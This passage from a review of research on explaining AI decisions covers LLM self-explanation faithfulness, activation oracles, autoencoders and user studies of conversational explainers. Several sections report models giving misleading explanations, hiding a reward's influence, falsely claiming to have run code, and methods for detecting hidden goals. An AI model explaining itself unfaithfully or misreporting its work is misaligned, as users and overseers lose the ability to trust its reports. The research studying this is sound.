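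*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar criticism. Prompts and follow-up questions are part of the procedure, so the interpretation depends on the path of the conversation. Suppose Alex asks whether the card balance was the problem, and the model agrees. In another conversation about the same refusal, Alex asks about the loans, and the model agrees again. Both transcripts read well, but neither shows which factor mattered. In SimXAI, by contrast, if Alex reached the same question through two different conversations, both should end in the same function call and the same number.

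Kim and colleagues' test could show which conversation left Alex better able to predict the model. But a researcher would have to run it afterwards, so it wouldn't help Alex during the conversation.

### Why David can't tell

Mathur and Desai's travel assistant shows what this is like for a user. It gave the child and the outdoors as its reasons, but David had also told it that he was on a budget, which it didn't mention. The budget may have made no difference or been decisive.

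Two kinds of assistant could have given this answer. The first weighs David's preferences and picks a destination that fits them. The second picks a place that appears often in its training data and, when David asks why, searches the conversation for facts that would justify the choice. Both can write the same sentence because both have the same messages to draw on. For the same reason, a more personal or detailed answer wouldn't help David tell them apart. Asking "Are you sure?" wouldn't help either, since it only produces another sentence of the same kind.

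David could learn more by starting a new conversation without mentioning the child and seeing whether the recommendation changes. He would have to do this several times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that this variability undermines existing tests of whether a model's explanations are faithful, since the explanations can vary between runs too.

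Kim and colleagues acknowledge that "models do not know why they behave as they do". They compare models to native speakers, who form fluent sentences but struggle to explain the grammar. They propose that the user and the model work out the reasons together by considering hypothetical cases. This works only if the user gives the model the changed case and sees what it does. If David only asks what the assistant would have recommended without the child, he gets a prediction, which may be as unreliable as the original explanation.

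### Testing reasons against behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this kind of experiment on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They assumed that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question about a person, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
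2. The researchers find a second person in the same dataset who differs in at most two features.
3. Another language model, the predictor, guesses what the first model will answer for the second person. It guesses once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it.
4. The first model answers for the second person, which shows whether the guesses were right.

Seven datasets supplied 1,000 pairs each, and five different predictors made the guesses. Since a predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

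NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If an explanation raises prediction accuracy from 70% to 76%, the NSG is 0.06/0.30, or 20%. An explanation that made every prediction correct would score 100%, and one that made predictions worse would score below zero.

All 18 models' explanations helped, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation of itself contains some information that an outsider can't reconstruct from the question and the answer.

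However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men, so anyone who had asked about only the first case would have wrongly believed that it followed the principle. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

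Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models gave misleading explanations mostly because they had trouble describing how they used the most relevant features. Attempts to hide bias didn't seem to be the main cause. When the models predicted people's incomes, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead if the two people differed in education, but no more likely if they differed in sex or race.

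The predictors were language models, so the study doesn't show that people would learn as much from the explanations. David also can't use it to tell whether his own explanation is one of the misleading ones. And an explanation can help people predict a model's answers without describing the process that produced them, just as ProPublica's linear model could predict COMPAS scores fairly well and still give the wrong reasons for them.

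Researchers disagree about whether larger models will solve the problem. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size in the Qwen 3 family, but saw no clear trend among proprietary models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, then checked whether it did. The success rate rose 12 points with each doubling in model size. This task may be easier than the one Mayne and colleagues set, because the model has to find only one change that works, while their predictors had to anticipate changes that the explanation might not have mentioned.

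A model can also leave out the fact that most affected its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave an odd number. When they added a formula indicating a reward for even numbers to the model's instructions, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The effect depended on the exact wording of the prompt, so it may not be common, but it shows that a model can fail to mention an influence strong enough to reverse its answer.

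### Training models on their own behaviour

If researchers can find out by experiment what influenced a model's answer, they can train a model to report it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They then removed the hint, ran the model again, and recorded whether its answer changed and to what. Finally, they trained a copy of the model to predict these results and tested it on new questions.

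In a second task, they changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. While the model was completing "Paris is the capital of", they replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether it now answered "Italy". They again trained a copy to predict the outcome. The table shows how often each explainer got the prediction exactly right.

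| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Before training on this task, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it changed in about half. A user who asked the model would therefore have concluded that hints hardly mattered. Training corrected most of this error, and training a copy of the same model worked better than training a different one. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to describe itself.

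Training changed the copy, so strictly speaking it describes the original model and not itself. Li and colleagues also warn that people may come to rely too much on such descriptions, and say that the descriptions always need checking with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

Researchers can also train models on explanations from other methods. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used feature attribution to produce one-word explanations and trained models on them. The models' explanations became more faithful, and training on one of three styles of explanation also improved the other two. But feature attributions can be wrong, and a model trained on them may learn their mistakes.

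*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a more general approach. It adds a third role to the conversation between user and assistant, an observer that answers questions about the assistant. The observer runs on the same network as the assistant, but its training rewards only accuracy about the assistant's behaviour. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it, but the observer reported that the code had not run.

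The researchers tested the observer on behaviours such as changing an ethical judgement to please the user, giving false answers under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. The observer's average AUC was 0.907, where 0.5 is chance. The assistant scored 0.776 when asked the same questions, and a more capable outside model that read the transcript scored 0.828. Two larger models trained on the observer's data reached only 0.684 and 0.647, so the observer seems to benefit from sharing a network with the assistant. After the training, the assistant also answered more reliably when questioned directly, scoring 0.892 on new transcripts.

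When the observer reasoned in writing before giving a probability, its score fell to 0.823, about the same as an outside model's. The study covered only one assistant, and one of its tests had only 40 cases. It also evaluated only yes-or-no judgements, such as whether the assistant had lied, and not the observer's answers to open questions like Alex's "why did you refuse me?"

### Questions to a second model

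A different approach is to pass a model's activations to another model and ask that one about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built such systems by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to study. An activation oracle works as follows:

1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers copy its activations at one layer. Each word or part of a word has its own list of numbers, v.
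2. They write a question for the oracle, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", with a placeholder in front of it for each list.
3. While the oracle processes the question, they add the copied numbers to its own activations h at the placeholders: h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖. The scaling makes the added part as large as h.
4. The oracle answers in words.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about hidden instructions given to the original model, such as "talk like a pirate". Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, or tasks where the oracle had to predict nearby words.

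To check whether an oracle can reveal something that the original model won't, researchers need to know the secret in advance. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On another test, involving secret coded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. These are clear improvements, but the oracle still got the word wrong about four times in five. It often answered even when its confidence was low, because nobody had trained it to express uncertainty.

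Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the published oracles on tasks related to safety. When they asked the oracles what a model was thinking as it solved mathematics, physics and logic problems, 49.4% of the answers were vague or generic. Correct answers were also hard to interpret, because an oracle can often work out the nearby text from the activations and then guess from that text, which Jakkli and colleagues call text inversion.

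To rule it out, they wrote pairs of problems. One version might give the length and width of a swimming pool, while the other gave only its floor area. They then picked 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's solutions to both versions. The model's internal state should have differed at these phrases, because one version was missing information. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing. Like David's second assistant, it could produce a plausible answer from the words alone.

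Some of these problems are fixable. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that the oracles tend to answer "no" to everything. On one test of whether a model was trying to please the user, an oracle was right only half the time, yet its AUC was 0.83, so its underlying scores contained useful information. Better training data made the answers more specific. Bauer and colleagues also recommend asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the questions with an answer. They acknowledge that their improved oracles still often make things up.

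An oracle's failure to find something is also weak evidence that it isn't there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can put it into words. In a post of the same title, the researchers report that an oracle built on top of a model with a secret word rarely recovered it. Sharing a network helped Li and colleagues' explainer and the observer, but here it seems to have come with a blind spot for the secret word.

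Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed, have a check built into their training. They describe activations without needing a question. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a description z. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training reduces the error

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. A description that leaves out important information should make the reconstruction worse. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

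In one case, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers then traced which internal features had influenced the output, and the results supported this explanation. Researchers can use the descriptions this way to form hypotheses, then test them with other methods.

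The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. False claims remained common throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise readers to trust general themes more than details, and to give more weight to claims that recur at several points in a text.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) helps to explain why the built-in check doesn't remove false claims. In its tests, true descriptions scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But they scored higher than fluent versions of the same description with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. Reconstruction rewards a description for identifying the right activation, which it can do while getting details wrong. More training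 may not help. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by changing the method, but found that long training could make the descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks.

Methods that read activations require access to the model's internals, which David and Alex don't have. The company that runs the travel assistant does, but it could also offer David something simpler. When he asks why, the system could rerun his request, leaving out the child, the outdoors or the budget each time, and show him which changes altered the recommendation. David could then see whether the reasons the assistant gave had made any difference, though not how it reached its choice.

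## What people misread in fixed explanations, and whether dialogue corrects it

David could draw the wrong conclusion from the travel company's reruns even if the results he sees are accurate. If leaving out the child doesn't change the destination, he might decide that the assistant ignores children, when his liking for the outdoors was enough to produce the same result. How often people make such mistakes affects whether they need a conversation. If most people read a clear and faithful display correctly, a bank could print one without also offering a conversation.

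### The apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people work better with a model they can read. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions almost always made the same predictions, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

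Of the 1,250 participants in this experiment, 252 estimated apartment prices without a model. The others first guessed what a model would predict for each apartment (a simulation task), then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature model's weights guessed its predictions best. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though following them more closely would have improved most people's estimates. People who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the predictions, worse even than those who saw no weights.

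The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added the full amount for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates for every apartment before they learned about the model, and the difference disappeared.

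Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights did worse again, but with it there was no significant difference between the groups.

The participants who saw two weights read the model correctly, since they could predict it better than anyone else, but they seem to have paid too little attention to the case in front of them. A bank clerk might work through Alex's formula correctly but miss that the file lists two loans Alex settled long ago. A warning about the file would help the clerk, but a conversation about the formula might not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, though they didn't test this. They studied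 lay people and one kind of model, so their results may not apply to experts.

### Data scientists and the age of 38

People who build models professionally also overlook problems that a display shows. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Six worked with a generalized additive model and its curves, and five with SHAP charts of a model made of many decision trees.

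The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, because data scientists often fill in missing values with an average. The predictions therefore spiked at 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed this problem, even though any expression of doubt or confusion counted as noticing. Only one noticed that the same type of job appeared under three names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike, commented "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and concluded that it made sense.

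Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names on the charts so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident in the model than the others, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it and rated it about as ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not.

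Participants also wrote what they thought the score on each chart's axis meant. For charts that explained a single prediction, 5.6% of participants described the score accurately and 16.4% gave an accurate but incomplete description. Another 23.4% just repeated the label, and 54.6% didn't understand it. Some may have understood more than they wrote, because the questions were open-ended and the survey took 44 minutes on average.

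People who used the additive model read the charts more accurately and with less effort than people who used SHAP. This supports Rudin's preference for interpretable models, but the two tools' charts also look different, and clearer charts could explain some of the gap. Kaur and colleagues recommend tools that allow two-way communication. One of their participants had asked whether the tool could follow up after the participant evaluated what it showed. They didn't build such a tool, so their study shows that professionals misread fixed explanations, but it doesn't test whether a conversation would help.

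### Conclusions that a display doesn't support

The data scientist who accepted the spike correctly read from the chart that the model gave people aged 38 the highest predictions, but mistook this for a fact about incomes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports similar mistakes in published research, including the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. No standard attribution method supports this claim without strong extra assumptions.

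Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often lay people draw such conclusions. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, and showed them four displays about a model that predicts the risk of a disease:

- the model itself, printed in full
- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall
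- a map of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual

The model was either a decision tree or a logistic regression, which computes a probability from a weighted sum. Both are interpretable, so the researchers could make sure every display was faithful to the model. Any mistake therefore came from how people read the display.

For each display, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The display gave enough information to determine whether only one of the statements was true. For example, the bar chart could show that glucose was the most important feature, but not whether a higher insulin level would raise the predicted risk.

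| Display | Correct on the statement it settles |
|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The printed model | 50% |

People did much worse on the statements that couldn't be judged from the displays. Even with the counterfactual, which had the best result, only 39% recognised that they could not infer an answer. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, though it was correct for four. With the bar chart and the printed model, those who wrongly drew a conclusion were also more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't draw one.

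Xuan and colleagues concluded that the displays people find easiest to understand are also the most misleading. The printed model doesn't fit this pattern well, because people found it hard to understand but did not do significantly better on the unsettled statement than with the map or the bar chart. Each display also had its own statements, and some may have been harder than others. The more reliable finding is that, with all four displays, people understood what was there better than they recognised what was missing. The result for the printed model also qualifies the case for readable models, since half of the participants misjudged a statement they could have checked against the complete model.

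### Nine people read Alex's charts

The 2023 study measured the mistakes but not the reasoning behind them. For *Explanation Navigator*, published in September 2026, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people for 70 to 90 minutes each. All had applied for a credit card, and none had formal training in machine learning. The participants reviewed the case of Alex, whom a neural network had scored 31 when approval required 50. They saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves, one at a time, and answered four questions about each using only that display. After each answer, they explained their reasoning.

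None of the displays had enough information to answer all four questions. The table shows how many of the nine worked out an answer anyway when the display was insufficient.

| Question | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest impact on the score? | Display answers it | 7 | 9 |
| Did the current value of a feature help or hurt? | Display answers it | 4 | 6 |
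| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | 4 | 1 | Display answers it |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | 3 | Display answers it | Display answers it |

Participants mostly read the displays correctly when the displays contained the answer, but otherwise they made plausible assumptions about how the displays worked. One saw that three features had contributed negatively and inferred that their values were too low and should go up. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones, an inference Wachter and colleagues had warned against.

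All nine participants ranked the features by the slope or shape of their ICE curves, which is a reasonable way to judge how strongly the prediction responds across a feature's whole range. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) similarly defines a feature's importance for a single case as the standard deviation of its ICE curve, which is larger when the prediction varies more. But the participants had to say what had produced Alex's current score. In the invented formula, payments have the curve that varies most, yet they contributed least to the refusal.

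All nine also assumed that Alex's curves would apply to other applicants. Goldstein and colleagues designed ICE curves because a feature's effect can differ from case to case.

The interviewers then showed all three displays on one dashboard, which contained the answers to all four questions. Participants tended to stick with the display they liked best. One had ranked the features from the ICE curves, saw a similar ranking in the feature attribution, and took this as proof that the curves could be used for ranking. Another couldn't understand the attribution, ignored it, and relied on the curves for everything.

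Participants could question a chatbot that, like other tool-calling systems, chose a suitable explanation method for each question and ran it. It showed them the right explanation but never told them why the one they had seen earlier could not answer their question. One participant read the feature attribution and still believed that the features in a counterfactual were the important ones. Another insisted on using the ICE curves because they also showed the effect of changes.

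With nine participants, the interviews can't show how common these mistakes are. Everyone used the dashboard and the chatbot after settling on an interpretation, so people who started with a chatbot might have done better. But the interviews show that a person can keep a wrong belief about one display even with the right display in front of them.

### Leaky explanations

Xuan and colleagues call such displays leaky explanations. They adapted the term from "leaky abstractions" in software, which the programmer Joel Spolsky described in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002). An abstraction hides complicated details so that people can ignore them. For example, the internet protocol TCP lets programs exchange data as if the network were reliable. If the network loses many packets of data, TCP still works but becomes very slow. A user who wants to know why then has to learn about the network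 that TCP was supposed to hide.

An explanation also hides how it was produced, which doesn't matter for some questions. Alex can see from an ICE curve that having one loan would give the highest score without knowing how the software drew the curve. But when Alex asks how much the loans contributed, the explanation becomes leaky, because a correct reading now depends on a hidden detail. Alex would have to know that a contribution is measured from an average that isn't on the plot to see that the curve can't show it. People who don't know the detail tend to replace it with an assumption, often without realising it.

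On this account, the mistake comes from the display and the reader together. The same ICE curve can be enough to answer one question but leave out information needed for another. This suggests that a bank can't solve the problem with a better chart, since every chart leaves something out. However, the account doesn't predict which assumption a person will make, and a system needs to know or find that out to correct them.

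### Four steps to a correction

The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that tries to correct a misreading before it provides new information. Suppose Alex is looking at the ICE curves and asks, "Which factor hurt me most?" The system proceeds as follows:

1. It identifies what Alex wants to know, which is how much each feature contributed to the current score.
2. It checks whether the display on the screen can answer this.
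3. Since the ICE curves can't, it tells Alex so and gives the reason: each curve shows how the score would respond to changes in one feature, not how much that feature contributed.
4. It shows a display that can answer the question, here a feature attribution, and explains why it is suitable.

If Alex had asked what would happen with one loan, the system would have answered from the curve and skipped the last two steps. The ICE curves stay on the screen, so Alex can compare the two displays.

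The design draws on research into how students give up misconceptions. Giving them only the correct information often fails. It works better to also tell them that their belief is wrong and why. The earlier chatbot in the interviews had provided only the correct information.

Like SimXAI, the system combines a language model, here GPT-5.1, with ordinary programs that compute the explanations. For the second step, it relies on the researchers' descriptions of each method's purpose, workings and limits, which include common misreadings from the interviews. Someone would have to write a description for each new method, and the system may be worse at catching mistakes that nobody anticipated. The researchers checked 100 questions from the later trial and found that the system had chosen the right tool for 83.

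### The trial

Xuan and colleagues tested the system online with 316 people, most of whom reported little knowledge of AI. Each person saw either feature attributions or ICE curves. For each type of explanation, there were three groups of just over 50 people. One group had only the chart and a short note about what it showed. A second could question a version of the chatbot that stated the chart's limits but didn't offer another display. The third had the full Explanation Navigator.

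Everyone first studied the charts of two applicants. The chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each one. All participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. They could answer four of these questions from the chart, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave that response when it was correct.

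| Chart | Chart only | Chatbot states the limits | Chatbot also shows a suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Without a chatbot, people recognised the limits of a feature attribution about as often as if they had guessed at random, and they did even worse with ICE curves. Both versions of the chatbot helped, and the full version helped significantly more. But people who used the full version still drew an unsupported conclusion on more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

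Scores on the answerable questions mostly rose, which suggests that the chatbots did more than teach people to answer "cannot tell" more often. With feature attributions, these scores rose from 67.6% to 79.2% in the group that heard about the limits and to 80.4% in the group with the full system. With ICE curves, the full system raised them by 13.4 points. The group that only heard about the limits of ICE curves may have become slightly too cautious. Xuan and colleagues don't state its score on the answerable questions, but their overall results imply about 72%, compared with 76% for the chart alone. That drop is small compared with the group's gain of 17.9 points on the unanswerable questions.

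People who were told only about the limits of the feature attribution rated it as less detailed than people who saw only the chart did. This dissatisfaction did not appear in the group that used the full system, which also showed people where to find the missing information. A bank that prints a warning about these limits without answering applicants' questions might leave them better informed but less satisfied.

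### What caused the improvement

The trial doesn't separate the effect of conversation from other differences between the groups. People with only the chart spent an average of 10.1 minutes on the study, while the chatbot groups spent 15.7 and 16.2 minutes, and the extra time is roughly what they spent with the chatbot. The chatbot groups may have learned more partly because they studied the charts for longer.

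The chatbot groups also received different instructions. Before they started, they read that their goal was to find out what the chart could and could not show, and they saw suggested questions about its limits. The group with only the chart knew that the quiz would ask whether the chart contained enough information, but had no comparable practice. A printed page that listed the limits and included a suitable second chart might have produced some of the same improvement. Xuan and colleagues argue that listing every limit in advance would overload people, but no group in the trial received such a list.

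At least some misreadings are predictable. If nearly everyone tries to rank features from ICE curves, the bank can print a warning next to the curves and put a feature attribution below it. The dashboard in the interviews had no such warnings, so its failure doesn't show that this page would fail. A conversation has a clearer advantage when a mistake is hard to predict, as with Kimi's algebra.

The comparison between the two chatbots is more informative because their users received the same instructions, spent similar amounts of time and asked similar numbers of questions (11.4 and 12.1 on average). The version that also showed a suitable explanation improved recognition of unanswerable questions by a further 16 points for feature attributions and 26 points for ICE curves. People seem to benefit from seeing a display that answers their question, as well as from being told that the current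 one doesn't.

However, no group used a chatbot that only fetched the suitable explanation. Xuan and colleagues left this version out because it had failed to correct people reliably in the interviews. The trial therefore can't show whether stating the limits is necessary or whether the second display accounts for most of the benefit. It also didn't test participants before they used the chatbot. The results show that the chatbot groups made fewer unsupported inferences afterwards, but not how often the chatbot corrected an existing mistake, which is what it is designed to do.

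Of the questions people asked the two chatbots, 77.5% were beyond the scope of the chart they were looking at. This fits the idea that people soon want to know more than any one display can show. But a language model classified the questions, the instructions had encouraged people to explore the chart's limits, and participants asked few questions beyond the required ten. An applicant like Alex might ask fewer questions, or none, and the Explanation Navigator can detect a misreading only if the person asks something that reveals it.

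The quiz also tested people's understanding of a chart's limits rather than their understanding of the neural network. Someone who was asked to rank features from Alex's ICE curves and answered "cannot tell" was correct, but might still not know which feature had counted most against Alex.

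## Whether asking questions improves understanding of a model

Researchers can use simulation tasks to test whether people understand a model, and not only the limits of a chart. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, where a person predicts the model's output for a case, from counterfactual simulation, where the person changes one fact about the case to get a different prediction. A forward question about the bank's formula might describe an applicant who makes 92% of payments on time, has two loans and uses 50% of the card limit. The score is 42, so the right answer is "approved". For a counterfactual question, a person might have to name one change that would get Alex approved. "One loan" and "20% utilisation" would both be right.

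In many trials of conversational explainers, participants answer questions such as what the model predicted for patient 42. These are easier than predicting a new decision, because participants with a working chatbot can ask it and copy the answer without learning anything about the model. High scores show that people can get information out of the system, which is useful, but not that they could predict the model's next decision without it.

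### Choosing questions instead of reading a report

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, used a simulation task to compare an interactive explanation with a fixed one. Their model predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age and occupation. They recruited 200 people online and ran the trial in three phases:

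1. Participants made predictions for several people without any help. This measured how far common sense would get them.
2. They studied the model. They guessed its prediction for one person, saw the actual prediction and received explanations. They then predicted the outcome for a slightly altered version of that person, and repeated this for others.
3. They predicted the model's output for the people from the first phase, again without help.

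In the second phase, one group received a written report with every available explanation. The other group saw a list of questions, clicked on the ones they wanted and read the answers in a chat window. They could ask which features mattered most or least, what would switch the prediction, what would keep it the same, or what would happen if one feature changed. The report contained the same answers in the same order as the list.

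Mindlin and colleagues analysed 107 participants, 54 who were given the report and 53 who chose questions. The groups did about equally well at the start, but those who chose questions predicted the model better at the end (p ≈ 0.004). Based on the published test statistic, a random participant who chose questions would score higher than a random participant given the report about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The p-value seems to come from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.008, so the result doesn't depend on which test is used.

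The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the model or how confident they were in their final predictions, so a survey of opinions would not have shown the benefit. The groups also did about equally well on the altered cases in the second phase, perhaps because everyone had just read an explanation of a very similar case.

Mindlin and colleagues excluded nearly half of the people they recruited from their analysis. Some had not finished, had rushed or had failed attention checks. They also removed people who justified their final answers with "work-life balance", a feature the researchers had added that never affected a prediction. People might make this mistake because they weren't paying attention, or because they hadn't learned from the explanations which features mattered. Removing people for a mistake that the explanations were supposed to prevent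 could distort the comparison in either direction.

A pilot study with 80 computer science students also suggests that the result may not carry over to every model. Every feature in its diabetes dataset was a number, and the students struggled to remember thresholds and apply them to new patients. Mindlin and colleagues switched to the income data partly because most of its features are categories, but Alex's formula is closer to the diabetes data.

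### Conversation or selection

Participants in this trial did not type questions, and the answers did not depend on what they had asked before. Apart from the chat window, the system resembled a list of frequently asked questions with collapsed answers. The trial is therefore weak evidence about conversation as Hilton and Miller describe it, where the explainer adapts to what the other person has said.

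The participants who chose questions may have done better because they read less at a time. They also had to decide what they wanted to know, and Mindlin and colleagues think this made them process the answers more deeply. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could add a group that receives the same answers, in the same order, that someone in the question group had selected. If this group learned just as much, the benefit would come from the shorter and better-ordered text, whereas if it learned less, the act of choosing would also help people learn.

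Some earlier evidence suggests that giving people more explanations isn't enough to improve their understanding of a model. Mindlin and colleagues cite an experiment by Hase and Bansal in which combining several explanations did not significantly improve people's ability to predict a model's behavior. This result fits the idea that a full report gives people too much to sort through. But the explanations were fixed, so the experiment doesn't show that letting people choose among them would have helped.

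The choice of questions may matter too. Mindlin and colleagues compared the 15 participants in the question group who improved most with the 15 who improved least. Those who improved most asked more questions, and typically began with the most important features before asking what would happen if a particular feature changed. Those who improved least more often started with a single feature and stopped sooner. Attentive people may both ask more and learn more, so this doesn't prove that the order of questions made the difference. Both groups rated the answers about changing a single feature as the least useful, even though the people who improved most had asked for them more than for anything else.

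If the order matters, a bank could use that order without a chatbot. A web page could start with the features that counted most in Alex's case and let Alex click each one to see the effect of changing it.

### An expert behind the chat window

In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) tested free conversation with a human expert. The 120 participants came from many academic disciplines and had never taken part in research on explainable AI. They saw pictures that three neural networks had given the same label, whether right or wrong, along with heatmaps of the regions that influenced each network's label. In each of five questions, they had to choose from the heatmaps alone which network would be most accurate on new pictures. Guessing would get one in three right.

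The researchers chose pictures for which the best network also had the most sensible heatmap. For example, its heatmap for a Siamese cat highlighted the head and body but not the background. Half of the participants saw heatmaps from LIME and half from Grad-CAM, a method that uses a network's internal activity.

After all 120 participants took a test, 60 of them discussed an example with what they believed was an AI system, though an expert was writing the replies. The conversations took 15 minutes on average. The other 60 spent 15 minutes rereading the material. Everyone then took the test again.

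| Heatmap | What people did in between | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Talked to the expert | 38% | 53% |
| LIME | Reread the material | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM | Talked to the expert | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM | Reread the material | 81% | 79% |

With either method, the conversation improved accuracy by about 12 percentage points more than rereading did. That is a little over half a question out of five, or about 0.6 standard deviations between participants.

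The type of heatmap made a much bigger difference. People who had only looked at Grad-CAM heatmaps got 82% right, while people who saw LIME heatmaps got 53% right even after talking to an expert. The pictures used for the two methods may not have been equally difficult, but a clearer heatmap can evidently help people more than a conversation about a confusing one.

Zhang and colleagues collected 397 questions from the conversations. Most concerned the basics, such as what a deep learning model is, what an explanation method does and how it produces a heatmap. Many of these questions are predictable, so comparing the expert with a written guide that answered them would have been a harder test than comparing the expert with rereading. The task also measured a narrower skill than predicting a model's output. A participant could do well after learning that a good network uses several parts of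 the animal and ignores the background, without being able to say how any of the networks would label a new picture.

Participants who talked to the expert also felt they understood the explanations better. Their ratings rose by about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.3 points or less for people who reread the material. But ratings did not match performance well. Before the conversation, people with Grad-CAM got twice as many questions right as people with LIME, but rated their understanding about the same, just above the middle of the scale.

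### Software in place of the expert

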